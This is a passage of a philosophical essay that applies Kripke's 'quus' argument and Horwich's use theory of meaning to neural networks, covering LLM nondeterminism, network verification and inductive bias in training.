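He can refuse them because he is a deflationist about truth. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and deflationists think there is nothing deeper to explain about truth once we have statements of this pattern. Inflationists think truth has an underlying nature that philosophers could discover, as chemists discovered the nature of water. The two sides disagree in the same way about what it is for a word to be true of something. For a deflationist, "green" is true of exactly the green things, and "plus" is true of a triple (x, y, z) if and only if x plus y is z. To find the extension of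 the German word "grün", he first learns that Germans use it as he uses "green". He concludes that it means green, and so is true of exactly the green things, without having to deduce the extension from how Germans behave.

### Sums within reach and beyond it

Horwich's weak and strong senses both concern a word's whole extension, including sums that nobody could ever do. To say that use fixes what a word applies to in the cases speakers can reach but not in all cases is only a gloss on his distinction, and it fits neither the 1995 argument nor the two demands in the 1998 chapter very well. The table shows where the size of the numbers makes a difference.

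| Sum | Could someone read off the right answer from use? (strong) | Must two words used exactly alike have the same right answer? (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| 68 + 57 | Perhaps, after weeding out errors | Yes, according to Horwich |
| Two numbers of three billion digits each | No, as Horwich concedes | Yes, according to Horwich |

A speaker's dispositions cover more than the observed cases but not every case, so a word's extension can be read off them only as far as they go. Weak determination has no such limit, because it compares one word with another and doesn't require anyone to have a disposition about a particular sum. Horwich therefore claims that use fixes meaning in all cases, including those where speakers have no dispositions, but in a sense that gives nobody a method for finding the extension.

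Two communities could follow the same law for "water", accepting that water is whatever has the nature of the stuff in "our seas", but have different stuff in their seas. Their words would then have different extensions. To keep weak determination, Horwich would presumably have to count the speakers' surroundings among the facts that constitute the word's meaning. "Plus" doesn't raise this problem, because a difference in surroundings couldn't make it true of different triples.

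### A community that says "quus"

Kripke's conclusion follows only if both premises are read in the same sense. In the weak sense, the second premise is that two words could have exactly the same use but different extensions. An imaginary community is supposed to show that this is possible. Its members say "quus" wherever we say "plus", but their word is true of different triples of numbers from ours. The differences begin with numbers too large for anyone in either community to compute.

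We can put the limit at three billion digits and define a word of our own, "plus\*". If both numbers have fewer than three billion digits, x plus\* y is x plus y. Otherwise it is 5. According to Horwich, the sceptic's example requires three things to be true together:

1. "Quus" is a primitive word, which the foreigners don't define in terms of other words.
2. "Quus" has the same extension as "plus\*".
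3. The foreigners use "quus" exactly as we use "plus".

Horwich sees only two ways to justify the second condition, and each violates one of the other conditions. One is to suppose that the foreigners defined "quus" using a word that means plus, as we defined "plus\*". But then "quus" isn't primitive, and its use can't match that of "plus". Anyone who understands our definition accepts that x plus\* y is 5 for numbers of three billion digits, but nobody accepts that x plus y is 5 for such numbers. A defined word always has some link of this kind to the words in its definition that those words don't have to themselves.

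Alternatively, the foreigners might be disposed to answer 5 when they meet numbers that large. In that case their use differs from ours, though we may be unable to observe enough of it to notice, and the example would show underdetermination and not indeterminacy. If neither explanation is available, the sceptic has only asserted that "quus" has the odd extension. Horwich concludes that Kripke still has to prove that "quus" could have that extension.

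Horwich's theory also answers one of Boghossian's complaints, that no human being could mean the redefined quus by a basic symbol without getting quus wrong. Horwich's laws are about the sentences people accept, which include general sentences as well as particular sums. Foreign children might learn the two equations for addition, restricted to short numbers, along with the sentence "For longer numbers, the answer is 5". They could accept that sentence all their lives without ever needing to apply it. Their word would differ from "plus" in use, and we would have good reason to say it means quus, even though every sum they did would agree with ours.

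### Miller's objection and Vignolo's defence

Alexander Miller replied to Horwich in 2000 that the sceptic doesn't need the strong sense of determination. As Vignolo reports him, Miller requires only that the fact that gives a word its meaning be inconsistent with the word's having a different extension. If a fact makes "quus" mean plus, for example, it must rule out "quus" meaning quus. Miller argues that no fact about the foreigners' dispositions does this, because they would have the same dispositions if "quus" had the odd extension. The requirement doesn't assume that truth has a hidden nature, and Miller argues that anyone who accepts weak determination must also accept the requirement.

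He also thinks Horwich has overlooked a third way to justify the second condition. A word can be simple in form and complex in meaning. "Quus" might contain no other words, and the foreigners might have no word for plus, but we would still use "plus" to state when "quus" applies.

The English word "bachelor" is complex in meaning, though no part of it means "unmarried" or "man". But its complexity shows in how people use it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Horwich's 2005 book, *Reflections on Meaning*, his law for the word is that people accept "The bachelors are the unmarried men". The foreigners accept nothing comparable about "quus" and a limit of three billion digits. Miller needs a word whose complexity doesn't show in its use, and he and Horwich disagree about whether there could be such a word. Vignolo makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that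 anyone who assumes "quus" might be complex in Miller's way has already assumed that words used alike might differ in extension.

Horwich blames Kripke's conclusion on inflationism, but Vignolo still agrees with Miller that a philosopher could treat truth as basic and unanalysable, as Donald Davidson did, and face the same sceptic. Vignolo instead blames the idea that meaning consists in truth conditions, so that "plus" means what it does by having a certain extension. Someone who holds this must match extensions directly to speakers' dispositions. Many extensions fit those dispositions, so two theorists could assign different ones on equally good evidence.

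A deflationist can't explain meaning in terms of truth without going in a circle. He accepts an account of truth for a foreign language only if it pairs each foreign sentence with a translation that preserves its meaning. He needs to know what the sentences mean before he can say when they are true, so he needs an account of meaning that doesn't rely on truth. Horwich's laws of use are meant to provide one.

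Vignolo then considers how a theorist who accepts both parts of Horwich's position would interpret the foreigners. In the theorist's own language, "plus\*" is a complex expression and "plus" is not, so they differ in use and therefore in meaning. The foreigners use "quus" as she uses "plus", not "plus\*", so "quus" means the same as "plus". By weak determination, the two then have the same extension, which is addition. The theorist reaches this conclusion by comparing one finite pattern of use with another, without having to build an infinite extension out of finitely many dispositions.

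This is a good answer to a sceptic who accepts that the theorist's own words have definite meanings. Vignolo says the sceptic must accept this, since assuming the opposite would beg the question. But Kripke's sceptic accepts it only to get the conversation started, and then asks what the theorist herself means by "plus". She has no other language to compare her own with. She can say that "plus" is true of (x, y, z) if and only if x plus y is z, but someone who had always meant quus by "plus" would accept the same sentence. Vignolo's argument therefore shows that the foreigners mean what we mean, but it provides no separate argument that we mean addition.

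### What makes it a law of addition?

Speaks asks what makes our use of "+" follow a law about sums and not the corresponding law about quums. As he states it, the law about sums is that we accept "x + y = z" if and only if "z" stands for the sum of x and y. This uses the notion of standing for something, which Horwich can't use in a basic law. A formulation closer to Horwich's laws for "and" and "true" would mention only the shapes of sentences, not sums or what any sign stands for. For example, the law might be that speakers are disposed to accept every sentence formed by replacing the letters in the two equations for addition with numerals.

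The sceptic can propose a rival law that speakers are disposed to accept all such sentences whose numerals have fewer than three billion digits. Nobody can read a longer numeral, so both laws fit everything anyone says or would say.

Miller and Olivia Sultanescu raise a similar objection to Warren in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*. They consider the reply that a disposition might make a speaker mean addition even though there is no contradiction in supposing that she has the disposition and means something else. They accept that this reply would defeat a simpler objection. But they ask how the dispositionalist can specify the disposition so that it makes her mean addition, rather than any of infinitely many other functions, without assuming that she means addition.

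Horwich could appeal to explanation, because the basic law is whichever one best explains the word's use. People stop adding because they get tired, forget or die, which is also why they stop knitting or reading aloud, so a special limit for "+" would explain nothing further. Scientists usually choose between laws this way. If someone hangs weights of up to 10 kilograms from a spring and finds that it stretches in proportion, they will expect the same at 11 and won't add a limit at 10 for no reason.

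But at 11 kilograms the spring will either keep stretching in proportion or not, and a simple law is a good guide to which. At three billion digits the adder does nothing, so the simpler law has no further behaviour to predict. Kripke made the related point that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses but can't show what makes them different. Horwich could insist that it is a fact about speakers which law explains their behaviour. That is defensible, but it relies on the notion of a basic law to draw a distinction that no behaviour reflects.

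Horwich can more safely answer that his argument about the foreigners doesn't depend on how we state the law. Whichever law governs our "plus" also governs their "quus", since they use "quus" exactly as we use "plus". The choice between two equivalent laws would matter only if we had to read the word's extension off the law, and Horwich has already rejected that requirement.

### Do these laws explain use?

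All of this assumes that each word has one basic law that explains its overall use. Michael Devitt notes that the only use Horwich mentions in *Meaning* is the acceptance of sentences, and people do many other things with words. Miller wonders how the law for "blue" could explain what someone says when she lies about a colour, calls something blue in the dark, or says that if the mousepad is blue then it is coloured. The reviewer of *Reflections on Meaning* raises similar cases for "red", such as someone who says "That is red" of a stolen car that the thieves have repainted green.

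Katzav thinks Horwich can handle Miller's examples. A liar wants to seem to accept that something is blue, so the law for accepting "blue" helps explain his choice of word. In the dark, people call a thing blue if they believe it would look clearly blue in good light, so a fuller version of the law would cover this case. People accept that blue things are coloured because whenever they accept that something is blue, they are also in a position to accept that it is coloured.

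Katzav's own objection is that people also use words without accepting the sentences they appear in, as in guesses, jokes, flirtation and conjecture. A chemist who conjectures that a flask contains phlogiston does not accept that it does. The law for "phlogiston" specifies only when to accept such sentences, so Katzav concludes that it can't explain why she uses the word in a conjecture. She may put forward a hypothesis because it is better than the available rivals and still think it unlikely to be true, so conjecture need not be even a tentative kind of acceptance.

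The objection is weaker for arithmetic. A shopper who guesses that 68 + 57 is more than 120 hasn't accepted that it is. But the sum she would accept after calculating would show her guess to be right, which helps to explain why "+" is the sign to use for that guess. Katzav allows the law an indirect role of this kind in lies, and it is hard to see why guesses should be different.

Katzav's second objection is more serious for Horwich. People ordinarily think that the meaning of a word helps to explain why they are disposed to use it as they do. If so, the meaning can't consist in those dispositions. Boghossian made a similar objection to Kripke's dispositionalist, and Horwich can give a similar reply, that one basic disposition explains all the others. But meaning would then not explain the basic disposition, and Katzav thinks the ordinary view requires it to.

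Katzav thinks that Horwich's theory conflicts with Horwich's own requirement that a theory of meaning respect common sense, and that it is too early to impose that requirement on anyone. He leaves open whether meaning consists in use. But Horwich can't easily give up the link between meaning and explanation, because he relies on it to pick out the basic law from everything else people say, and so to distinguish the woman who forgets to carry from someone who means an odd function.

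### For readers who are not deflationists

Someone who thinks that truth has an underlying nature can still accept Horwich's diagnosis of the two-premise argument. Soames made a similar criticism of Kripke by distinguishing senses of "determine". Someone with this view of truth can also agree that Kripke's example of the foreign community doesn't prove that words with the same use can differ in extension, because Kripke builds the difference into his description of the community.

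She needn't accept Horwich's conclusion. He starts from the claim that meaning consists in use and infers that use fixes the extension, since words with the same meaning have the same extension. For her, a word's being true of certain triples is a real relation that something has to establish, and nothing in our use of "plus" seems to establish it for numbers of three billion digits. If meaning does fix the extension for those numbers, she will infer that meaning involves more than use.

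Deflationism about truth wouldn't give her much reason to adopt Horwich's theory of meaning in any case. The reviewer of *Reflections on Meaning* points out that Newton's theory of gravity is compatible with a deflationary view of truth without being a deflationary theory of gravity. Horwich's laws are ambitious causal claims about why people speak as they do. They have to succeed as explanations, and so far he has given very few of them. Vignolo claims only that Horwich's defence works if we grant both deflationism and the use theory, and he allows that there may be good reasons to reject either. He also sets aside the objection from error.

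Weak determination also leaves open whether extensions are definite, even if two words must have the same one. If nothing settles whether "plus" gives the sum or 5 for two enormous numbers, then nothing settles it for "quus" either, and the two words still match. The argument about the foreigners doesn't exclude this possibility, which is close to Boghossian's own conclusion that meaning is indeterminate if natural facts alone determine it.

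Horwich has to use the deflationary pattern to show that every addition problem has exactly one right answer. "Plus" is true of (x, y, z) if and only if x plus y is z, and for any x and y there is exactly one such z. But the same pattern makes "table" true of exactly the tables, and few people think that this gives tables an exact minimum number of atoms. Horwich could answer that speakers treat the two words differently, because everyone who can add accepts that two numbers have exactly one sum. But quus also gives exactly one answer for every pair, so accepting that sentence doesn't favour plus. Other general sentences do, such as "A sum is never smaller than either of the numbers added", but they rule out quus for enormous numbers only if "never" covers enormous numbers too.

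## Do a network's weights fix its output on every input?

A single line is enough to list the facts that produce a small neural network's outputs. Nobody can list the corresponding facts about a speaker's brain, so philosophers who argue about "plus" have to guess at the laws behind her use of the word.

### Two networks with the same record

Networks A and B have the architecture of the toy network for sums, with a fourth weight added so that it treats both numbers alike. ReLU(z), short for "rectified linear unit", is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For two numbers x and y, the output of either network is:

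w₁ × x + w₂ × y + w₃ × ReLU(x − 56) + w₄ × ReLU(y − 56)

In A the four weights are 1, 1, 0 and 0. In B they are 1, 1, −1 and −1. So the outputs are:

A: x + y
B: x + y − ReLU(x − 56) − ReLU(y − 56)

When both numbers are below 57, both ReLU terms are 0 and B's output is the ordinary sum. For 68 and 57 the terms are 12 and 1, so B's output is 125 − 12 − 1 = 112. In effect, B replaces any number above 56 with 56 and then adds.

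| Inputs | A | B | Quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 57 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 112 | 5 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 2,000 | 112 | 5 |

B isn't quus, but a slightly larger network matches quus on all whole numbers. Let b be B's output, and let s be ReLU(x − 56) − ReLU(x − 57) + ReLU(y − 56) − ReLU(y − 57), which counts how many of the two numbers are above 56. The larger network's output is:

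ReLU(b − 112 × s) + 5 × (s − ReLU(s − 1))

If s is 0, this equals b, the sum. If s is 1 or 2, the first term is 0, because b is never more than 112, and the second term is 5. A neural network can therefore compute quus.

Suppose an engineer shows us the outputs of A or B, without saying which, for all 3,249 sums of two numbers below 57. We couldn't tell from these outputs which network produced them, but we could by looking at w₃ and w₄. Together with the architecture, the four weights give an output for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever try.

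Before we examine the network, we don't know whether it will output 125 or 112 for 68 and 57. But its weights already fix the output, so this is underdetermination, not indeterminacy. Horwich draws the same contrast for foreigners who are already disposed to answer 5 for enormous numbers. The network is an easier case because we can inspect its weights or enter 68 and 57 and see the output.

If the arithmetic is exact, the weights of A and B determine their outputs in both of Horwich's senses. Two networks with the same architecture and weights must give the same output for any input, and we can work out that output from the weights. Large language models are a more complicated case.

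### Random sampling

A language model's weights produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The program that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities, usually draws the next token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a model gives "125" a probability of 90% as the answer to 68 + 57 and "115" the other 10%. The weights fix only those probabilities, not which answer a particular person gets. Someone who asked 1,000 times would get about 100 wrong answers.

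Engineers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before it calculates the probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the token with the highest score more likely. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the 90% in the example to about 99%. At temperature 0, the program always picks the top token. Engineers can also make the random draws repeatable. Computers usually generate such draws with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws.

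Either method should give the same output every time for the same input, but in practice they often don't. Willison (2025) says that why fixed seeds fail to do this is a very common question about language models.

### Rounding

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of additions can therefore change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

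The order varies mainly with the number of requests that a server processes together, known as the batch size. A user who sends the same prompt twice may share the chip with seven other requests the first time and 31 the second. That difference can change her answer, although the content of the other requests does not affect it. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies by chance, depending on which part of a chip finishes first, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical every time.

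*The Unseen Variable* reports that in the company's main measurement, the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts in 1,000 attempts at temperature 0. After the company replaced the routines with ones that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this fix.

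In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 token choices that a small Qwen model made when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of them, about 1 in 500. Running the model alone again changed none. The top two scores were less than 0.05 apart in all 62 cases, but in only 4.3% of choices overall. In another test of the same size, batching changed 320 choices in a coarse 16-bit number format, 45 in a finer 16-bit format and none in a 32-bit format.

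If a model scores "125" far above every other answer, batching won't change its answer. Long outputs are more likely to change, because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the text. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's output in a batch of eight first differed from its output when it ran alone at token 58, while its outputs in batches of 32 and 128 matched the output from running alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics chips also affect the output.

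This variation is still not indeterminacy, because the output at temperature 0 normally stays the same if we hold constant the weights, the prompt, the software, the chips, the number format and the batch size. The output depends on more than the weights, much as the bookkeeper's answer depends on whether she has slept. A user of a language model can't see the batch size, so the variation looks random to her. Engineers can also remove the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences when they ran the same operation on Apple's chips.

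Rounding affects even network A. The float16 format can represent every whole number up to 2,048 but not 2,049. If A runs in float16, its output for 2,048 and 1 is 2,048. A's weights specify addition only if the arithmetic is exact. In float16 they specify a function that, like quus, agrees with addition for small numbers but not always for larger ones.

### Sums that don't fit

Language models also accept only a limited amount of text. Suppose the limit is a million tokens and each token holds at most three digits. The model can then take in at most three million digits, so two numbers of three billion digits each won't fit. The program will report an error or cut off part of the question.

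In some architectures, the weights don't specify an output for every input, even in principle. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a separate learned list of numbers for each of 1,024 positions in a text, but none for position 1,025. Someone could extend the model to longer texts in many ways, but there is no fact about which token GPT-2's own weights give for a text of 1,025 tokens.

Other architectures don't have this gap. Here is a small network that adds one column at a time, like a child at school. For each column it takes the two digits, a and b, and the carry, c, from the column to the right:

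s = a + b + c
new carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)
digit to write = s − 10 × new carry

For the units digits of 68 + 57, s is 8 + 7 = 15, so the new carry is 6 − 5 = 1 and the digit is 5. For the tens digits, s is 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so the new carry is 3 − 2 = 1 and the digit is 2. The last carry is the 1 at the front of 125.

This network needs to keep only the carry from one column to the next, however many digits the numbers have. It never handles a number above 19, so rounding doesn't affect its output. Its weights specify an output for every pair of whole numbers, in the way that Warren thinks a speaker's dispositions to take single steps do. But every machine that runs the network will eventually wear out, so no physical network produces an output for every sum.

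### Outputs that nobody can survey

Even if the weights fix every output, we may be unable to find out what all the outputs have in common. We can run the network to learn its output for one pair of numbers. But there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take more than 3,000 years.

Reasoning about the weights can sometimes replace testing. Each of B's two ReLU terms is either zero or positive, which gives four possible patterns. B's output in these patterns is x + y, 56 + y, x + 56 or 112. Checking these four cases shows that B's output never exceeds 112 on any of its infinitely many inputs. But each additional ReLU can double the number of patterns, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ (a 91-digit number), too many to check one by one.

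In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues gave strong reason to doubt that there is always a shortcut. They proved that deciding whether any input within certain limits gives a ReLU network an output within certain limits is NP-complete. If such an input exists, someone who has found it can quickly demonstrate this by running the network. But a method that quickly solved every case of the problem would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

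The idea of the proof is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose a puzzle has many unknowns, each of which can be true (1) or false (0), and 1,000 conditions that each require at least one of three unknowns to be true. For a condition on a, b and c, a network can calculate:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if all three are false. If a condition requires a to be false, the network uses 1 − a instead of a. The network then adds up the results for all 1,000 conditions, and its output reaches 1,000 only for a solution to the puzzle. So anyone who could always tell quickly whether the output ever reaches 1,000 could also tell quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution. (The full proof has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1 as well.)

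NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so some networks can still be easy to check, and checking B took four lines. But someone who has all of a network's weights may still be unable to answer a question like "Does this network ever give a wrong sum?"

No general method can tell whether a network that runs in a loop with unlimited memory will ever finish its answer. If such a network can read and write in that memory, then with suitable weights it can carry out any computer program. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a program P could do so, someone could write a second program that runs P on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what P predicts, so P would be wrong about that program.

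Even here, the system's behaviour is determinate, because each step follows from the one before, and the system will either stop or run forever. Real machines have finite memories, so without random inputs they must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat themselves. In principle, someone could wait to see which happens, but there may be far too many states for this to be practical.

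### Kripke's argument about machines

A speaker might try to answer Kripke's sceptic by saying that her brain is a machine that adds. Kripke discussed machines briefly in his 1982 book and at more length in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) sets out those lectures from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are like states of a program the brain runs.

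He began with machines that have a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it receives them column by column, as the small network above does. But it can't multiply numbers of every length, because the memory needed grows with the numbers. If multiplying meant running a program that gives the product in every case, no machine of this kind could multiply.

A functionalist could appeal to a program that assumes unlimited memory, but a program is abstract, and any machine that runs it is a physical object that sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down. Burgess's counterpart of quus is "nultiplication", which matches multiplication up to some enormous limit and gives 0 beyond it. Nultiplication could fit everything a calculator ever does.

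Kripke's main objection is to the reply that the calculator would give the product for larger numbers too if it didn't malfunction or wear out. Whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on which program it is supposed to run. We can learn from physics that a wire has melted, but not that the melting is a fault, because someone might have designed the wire to melt, as in a fuse. We rarely notice this problem with ordinary computers because we know roughly what their designers intended, but a machine that "just fell from the sky" would have no designer to consult.

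Suppose the machine from the sky is a chip that runs network B. One engineer says it is an adder with a fault that affects numbers above 56. Another says it is a payroll device for a firm that pays for at most 56 hours a week. If the second engineer is right, the device is working correctly when an employee who works 68 hours one week and 57 the next gets paid for 112. The engineers can agree about every weight and every output and still disagree about whether the chip needs repair.

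Kripke's argument is therefore an objection to the claim that the physical facts about the chip settle which function it is supposed to compute. It doesn't make the chip's output for 68 and 57 uncertain. The phrase "the network's weights" can hide this difference. If a hardware fault changes w₃ from 0 to −1 in a chip that runs A, the chip will output 113 for 68 and 57. Engineers will call this an error because they know which weights they meant to load, but to predict the output we need the weights the chip now contains.

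### Stabler's wire and Buechner's circle

The computer scientist Edward Stabler heard one of Kripke's talks and replied in 1987. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small addition to the standard account of physical computation avoids Kripke's criticisms without circularity. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes his definition. In plainer words, a physical system computes a function f if and only if:

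1. There is a way to read its input states as inputs of f and its output states as values of f.
2. Physical laws guarantee that, in certain circumstances and if the system operated normally for long enough, each input would lead to the output that f gives for it.

Stabler's example is a wire. If you send some number of electrical pulses in at one end, the same number comes out at the other. On his account, the wire computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged.

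Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most 10 pulses and that nothing comes out if someone sends in more. We could call it an identity device with a narrow range. But it could equally be a device for "quidentity", a function that returns numbers up to the limit unchanged and returns 0 for anything above it. Stabler can say that the wire would transmit 11 pulses if it continued to operate normally, but a quidentity device that operates normally transmits nothing when it receives 11 pulses.

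Jeff Buechner (2011) presses the same objection in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*. He argues that we know a machine has broken down only if we assume that it computes the function we take it to compute. To find out which function that is, we have to idealize the machine's behaviour by ignoring its breakdowns, but we can't tell which events are breakdowns until we know the function.

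Stabler can at least partly avoid this circularity. Ramos-Díaz notes that "normal" may mean either what physical laws lead us to expect or what agrees with the rule. A chip maker can use the first meaning by stating the temperatures and voltages at which its transistors switch reliably, before anyone decides whether the chip will run A or B. These conditions don't mention addition, but they are enough to distinguish A from B, since under them one chip outputs 125 for 68 and 57 and the other outputs 112. On Stabler's definition, the chip from the sky computes B's function, and an engineer who calls it a faulty adder can only mean that somebody wanted a different chip.

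The same reply doesn't help with the eleventh pulse, because this wire carries at most 10 pulses at any temperature and voltage. We would have to imagine a better wire, and Boghossian's objection about the Volkswagen with a Ferrari's power then applies, because what a better wire would do is not a fact about this one. Kripke's argument is therefore strongest for inputs that a machine can't take, while Stabler's account works for the rest.

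Stabler's first condition also leaves open how to interpret a system's output. If we count each output pulse from the wire as two, the wire doubles numbers. The same choice of interpretation arises in a language model, where the calculation selects a token's number and a separate table converts that number to text. If someone swapped the table's entries for "125" and "5", the model would print "5" where it used to print "125", even though no weight had changed. Engineers make this choice by picking a table, just as they choose an architecture.

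### How far the argument reaches

Kripke thinks that the designer's intentions determine which program a manufactured machine is supposed to run. This helps only if those intentions are definite. If the designer intends a chip to add, the sceptic can ask what makes this an intention to add rather than to quadd. The chip's function for large numbers would then be no more definite than the designer's intention.

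Ramos-Díaz thinks the explanation has to end with a human mind that isn't wholly physical. He argues that physical properties alone can't make anything follow a definite mathematical rule, since they always fit several incompatible rules. People do follow such rules, so he concludes that there must be more to them than their physical properties. Feser (2012) similarly claims in *Kripke contra computationalism* that no physical feature of a computer can determine whether it adds or quadds, however many outputs it produces.

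A physicalist, who thinks that everything is physical, can question whether people follow rules this definite. Ramos-Díaz answers that anyone who denies that mathematical and logical rules exist undermines their own argument, because making it requires reasoning by such rules. This is a good answer to someone who rejects rules altogether, but the physicalist could deny only that our rules are definite for numbers beyond all human and mechanical reach. Her argument needs no inference long enough to be beyond that reach. The wire example gives her no reason to deny more than this, because identity and quidentity agree on every input that the wire can carry.

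Burgess mentions another way to avoid relying on intentions. The philosopher David Lewis and his followers held that some distinctions belong to nature itself, independently of human interests. On this view, our use of a term only has to come close enough to the boundary between multiplication and its rivals for nature to fix the rest, as a diamond cutter's tap splits a crystal along a plane that was already there. Burgess doesn't refute the idea, but he says he can respond only with an "incredulous stare". If the idea is right, it could favour identity over quidentity for the wire's eleventh pulse, even though no pulse would come out.

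## What decides how training extends beyond its examples?

Networks A and B give the same output for every sum of two numbers below 57, so those sums alone can't explain why training would end with one network rather than the other. Similarly, Wittgenstein's pupil presumably saw the same examples of "+2" as his classmates, but after 1000 he wrote 1004 where they would have written 1002. The difference has to come from something about the learner, which is called its inductive bias.

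### Why the examples can't decide

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, no way of learning beats any other if we average over everything there could be to learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether her oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Suppose she starts by guessing "tasty" and then always expects the same as the day before. She is right all three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three and never in one. The tally would be the same if she always expected the opposite of the day before, because under any method each history produces a different pattern of right and wrong guesses.

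A short version of the theorem comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Take a finite set of inputs and k possible outputs, and let an unknown function assign one output to each input. A learner sees the function's values for some of the inputs and guesses the rest by any method it likes. If every possible function is equally probable, the expected share of wrong guesses on the unseen inputs is

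(k − 1) / k

for every learner and every choice of training inputs.

Suppose the inputs are all pairs of whole numbers below 100, the outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and every function from inputs to outputs is equally probable. After seeing all 3,249 sums of numbers below 57, any learner can expect to get 99.9% of the remaining pairs wrong. The sums it has seen are no evidence about the others, because for every function that fits them and gives 125 for 68 + 57, there is an equally probable one that gives 5 and is otherwise the same.

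The result depends entirely on that assumption, and nobody has a good reason to accept it. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under it, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that accepting it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They conclude, more modestly, that any method that takes in only data must have some inductive bias, and that no such method does well on every problem.

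This is closer to Hume's problem than to Kripke's. The theorem assumes that the unknown function has a definite value for 68 and 57, so there is a correct answer even though the examples don't determine it.

### Weights that the error never reaches

The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In the toy network for sums, it never changes w₃ or w₄ if both numbers in every training sum are below 57. It therefore doesn't add B's extra terms to A or remove them from B.

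Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay. At each step it shrinks every weight by a small proportion, say 0.1%, whether or not the weight affects the error. After 1,000 steps, B's two extra weights have gone from −1 to about −0.37, and its output for 68 and 57 has risen from 112 to about 120. After 10,000 steps the extra weights are almost 0 and the output is almost 125. (Weight decay also pulls w₁ and w₂ slightly below 1, but training to reduce the error keeps them close to it.) Something similar happens in larger networks. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, researchers added false connections to networks modelled on known biological interactions, and found that a stronger penalty pruned them more effectively.

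So weight decay turns B into an adder, but only because of how we built B. Suppose we replace the two inputs x and y with capped versions, which equal the number itself up to 56 and stay at 56 for anything larger, and keep the two units that measure the excess over 56. The new network can compute exactly the same functions as the old one, because any number is its capped version plus its excess. But the weights that produce each function are different:

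| What the four weights multiply | Weights for A's function | Weights for B's function | Function that weight decay leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers, both excesses | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | A's (125 for 68 and 57) |
| Both capped numbers, both excesses | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | B's (112 for 68 and 57) |

In both networks, the training examples never affect the weights on the excesses, and weight decay shrinks those weights to 0. The old network then computes addition, and the new one computes B's function. The two networks have the same examples, penalty and set of available functions, and differ only in architecture.

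Starting values can matter even when the error reaches every weight. Suppose we train a simple network, with output w₁ × a + w₂ × b, only on doubles such as 3 + 3 and 20 + 20. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit these examples perfectly. Because a and b are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If they start at 0 and 0, they end at 1 and 1, and the network adds. If they start at 0.5 and 0.3, they end at 1.1 and 0.9, and the output for 68 and 57 is 126.1. If they start at 2 and 0, the network already fits the examples and never changes. It doubles its first number, like the pupil who wrote the even numbers by doubling, so its output for 68 and 57 is 136.

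The training method also matters. When both weights start at 0, gradient descent arrives at addition, but a program that adjusted w₁ as far as possible before changing w₂ would end at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, which is the doubler. Gradient descent from 0 finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the same fact to analyse a much larger model.

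### Marcus's identity task

In 1998 the psychologist Gary Marcus described a task that people find trivial but that the standard networks of the time failed. The learner has to copy five-digit binary numbers, such as 00110, but during training sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Marcus reported that people who have learned the task copy odd numbers without trouble.

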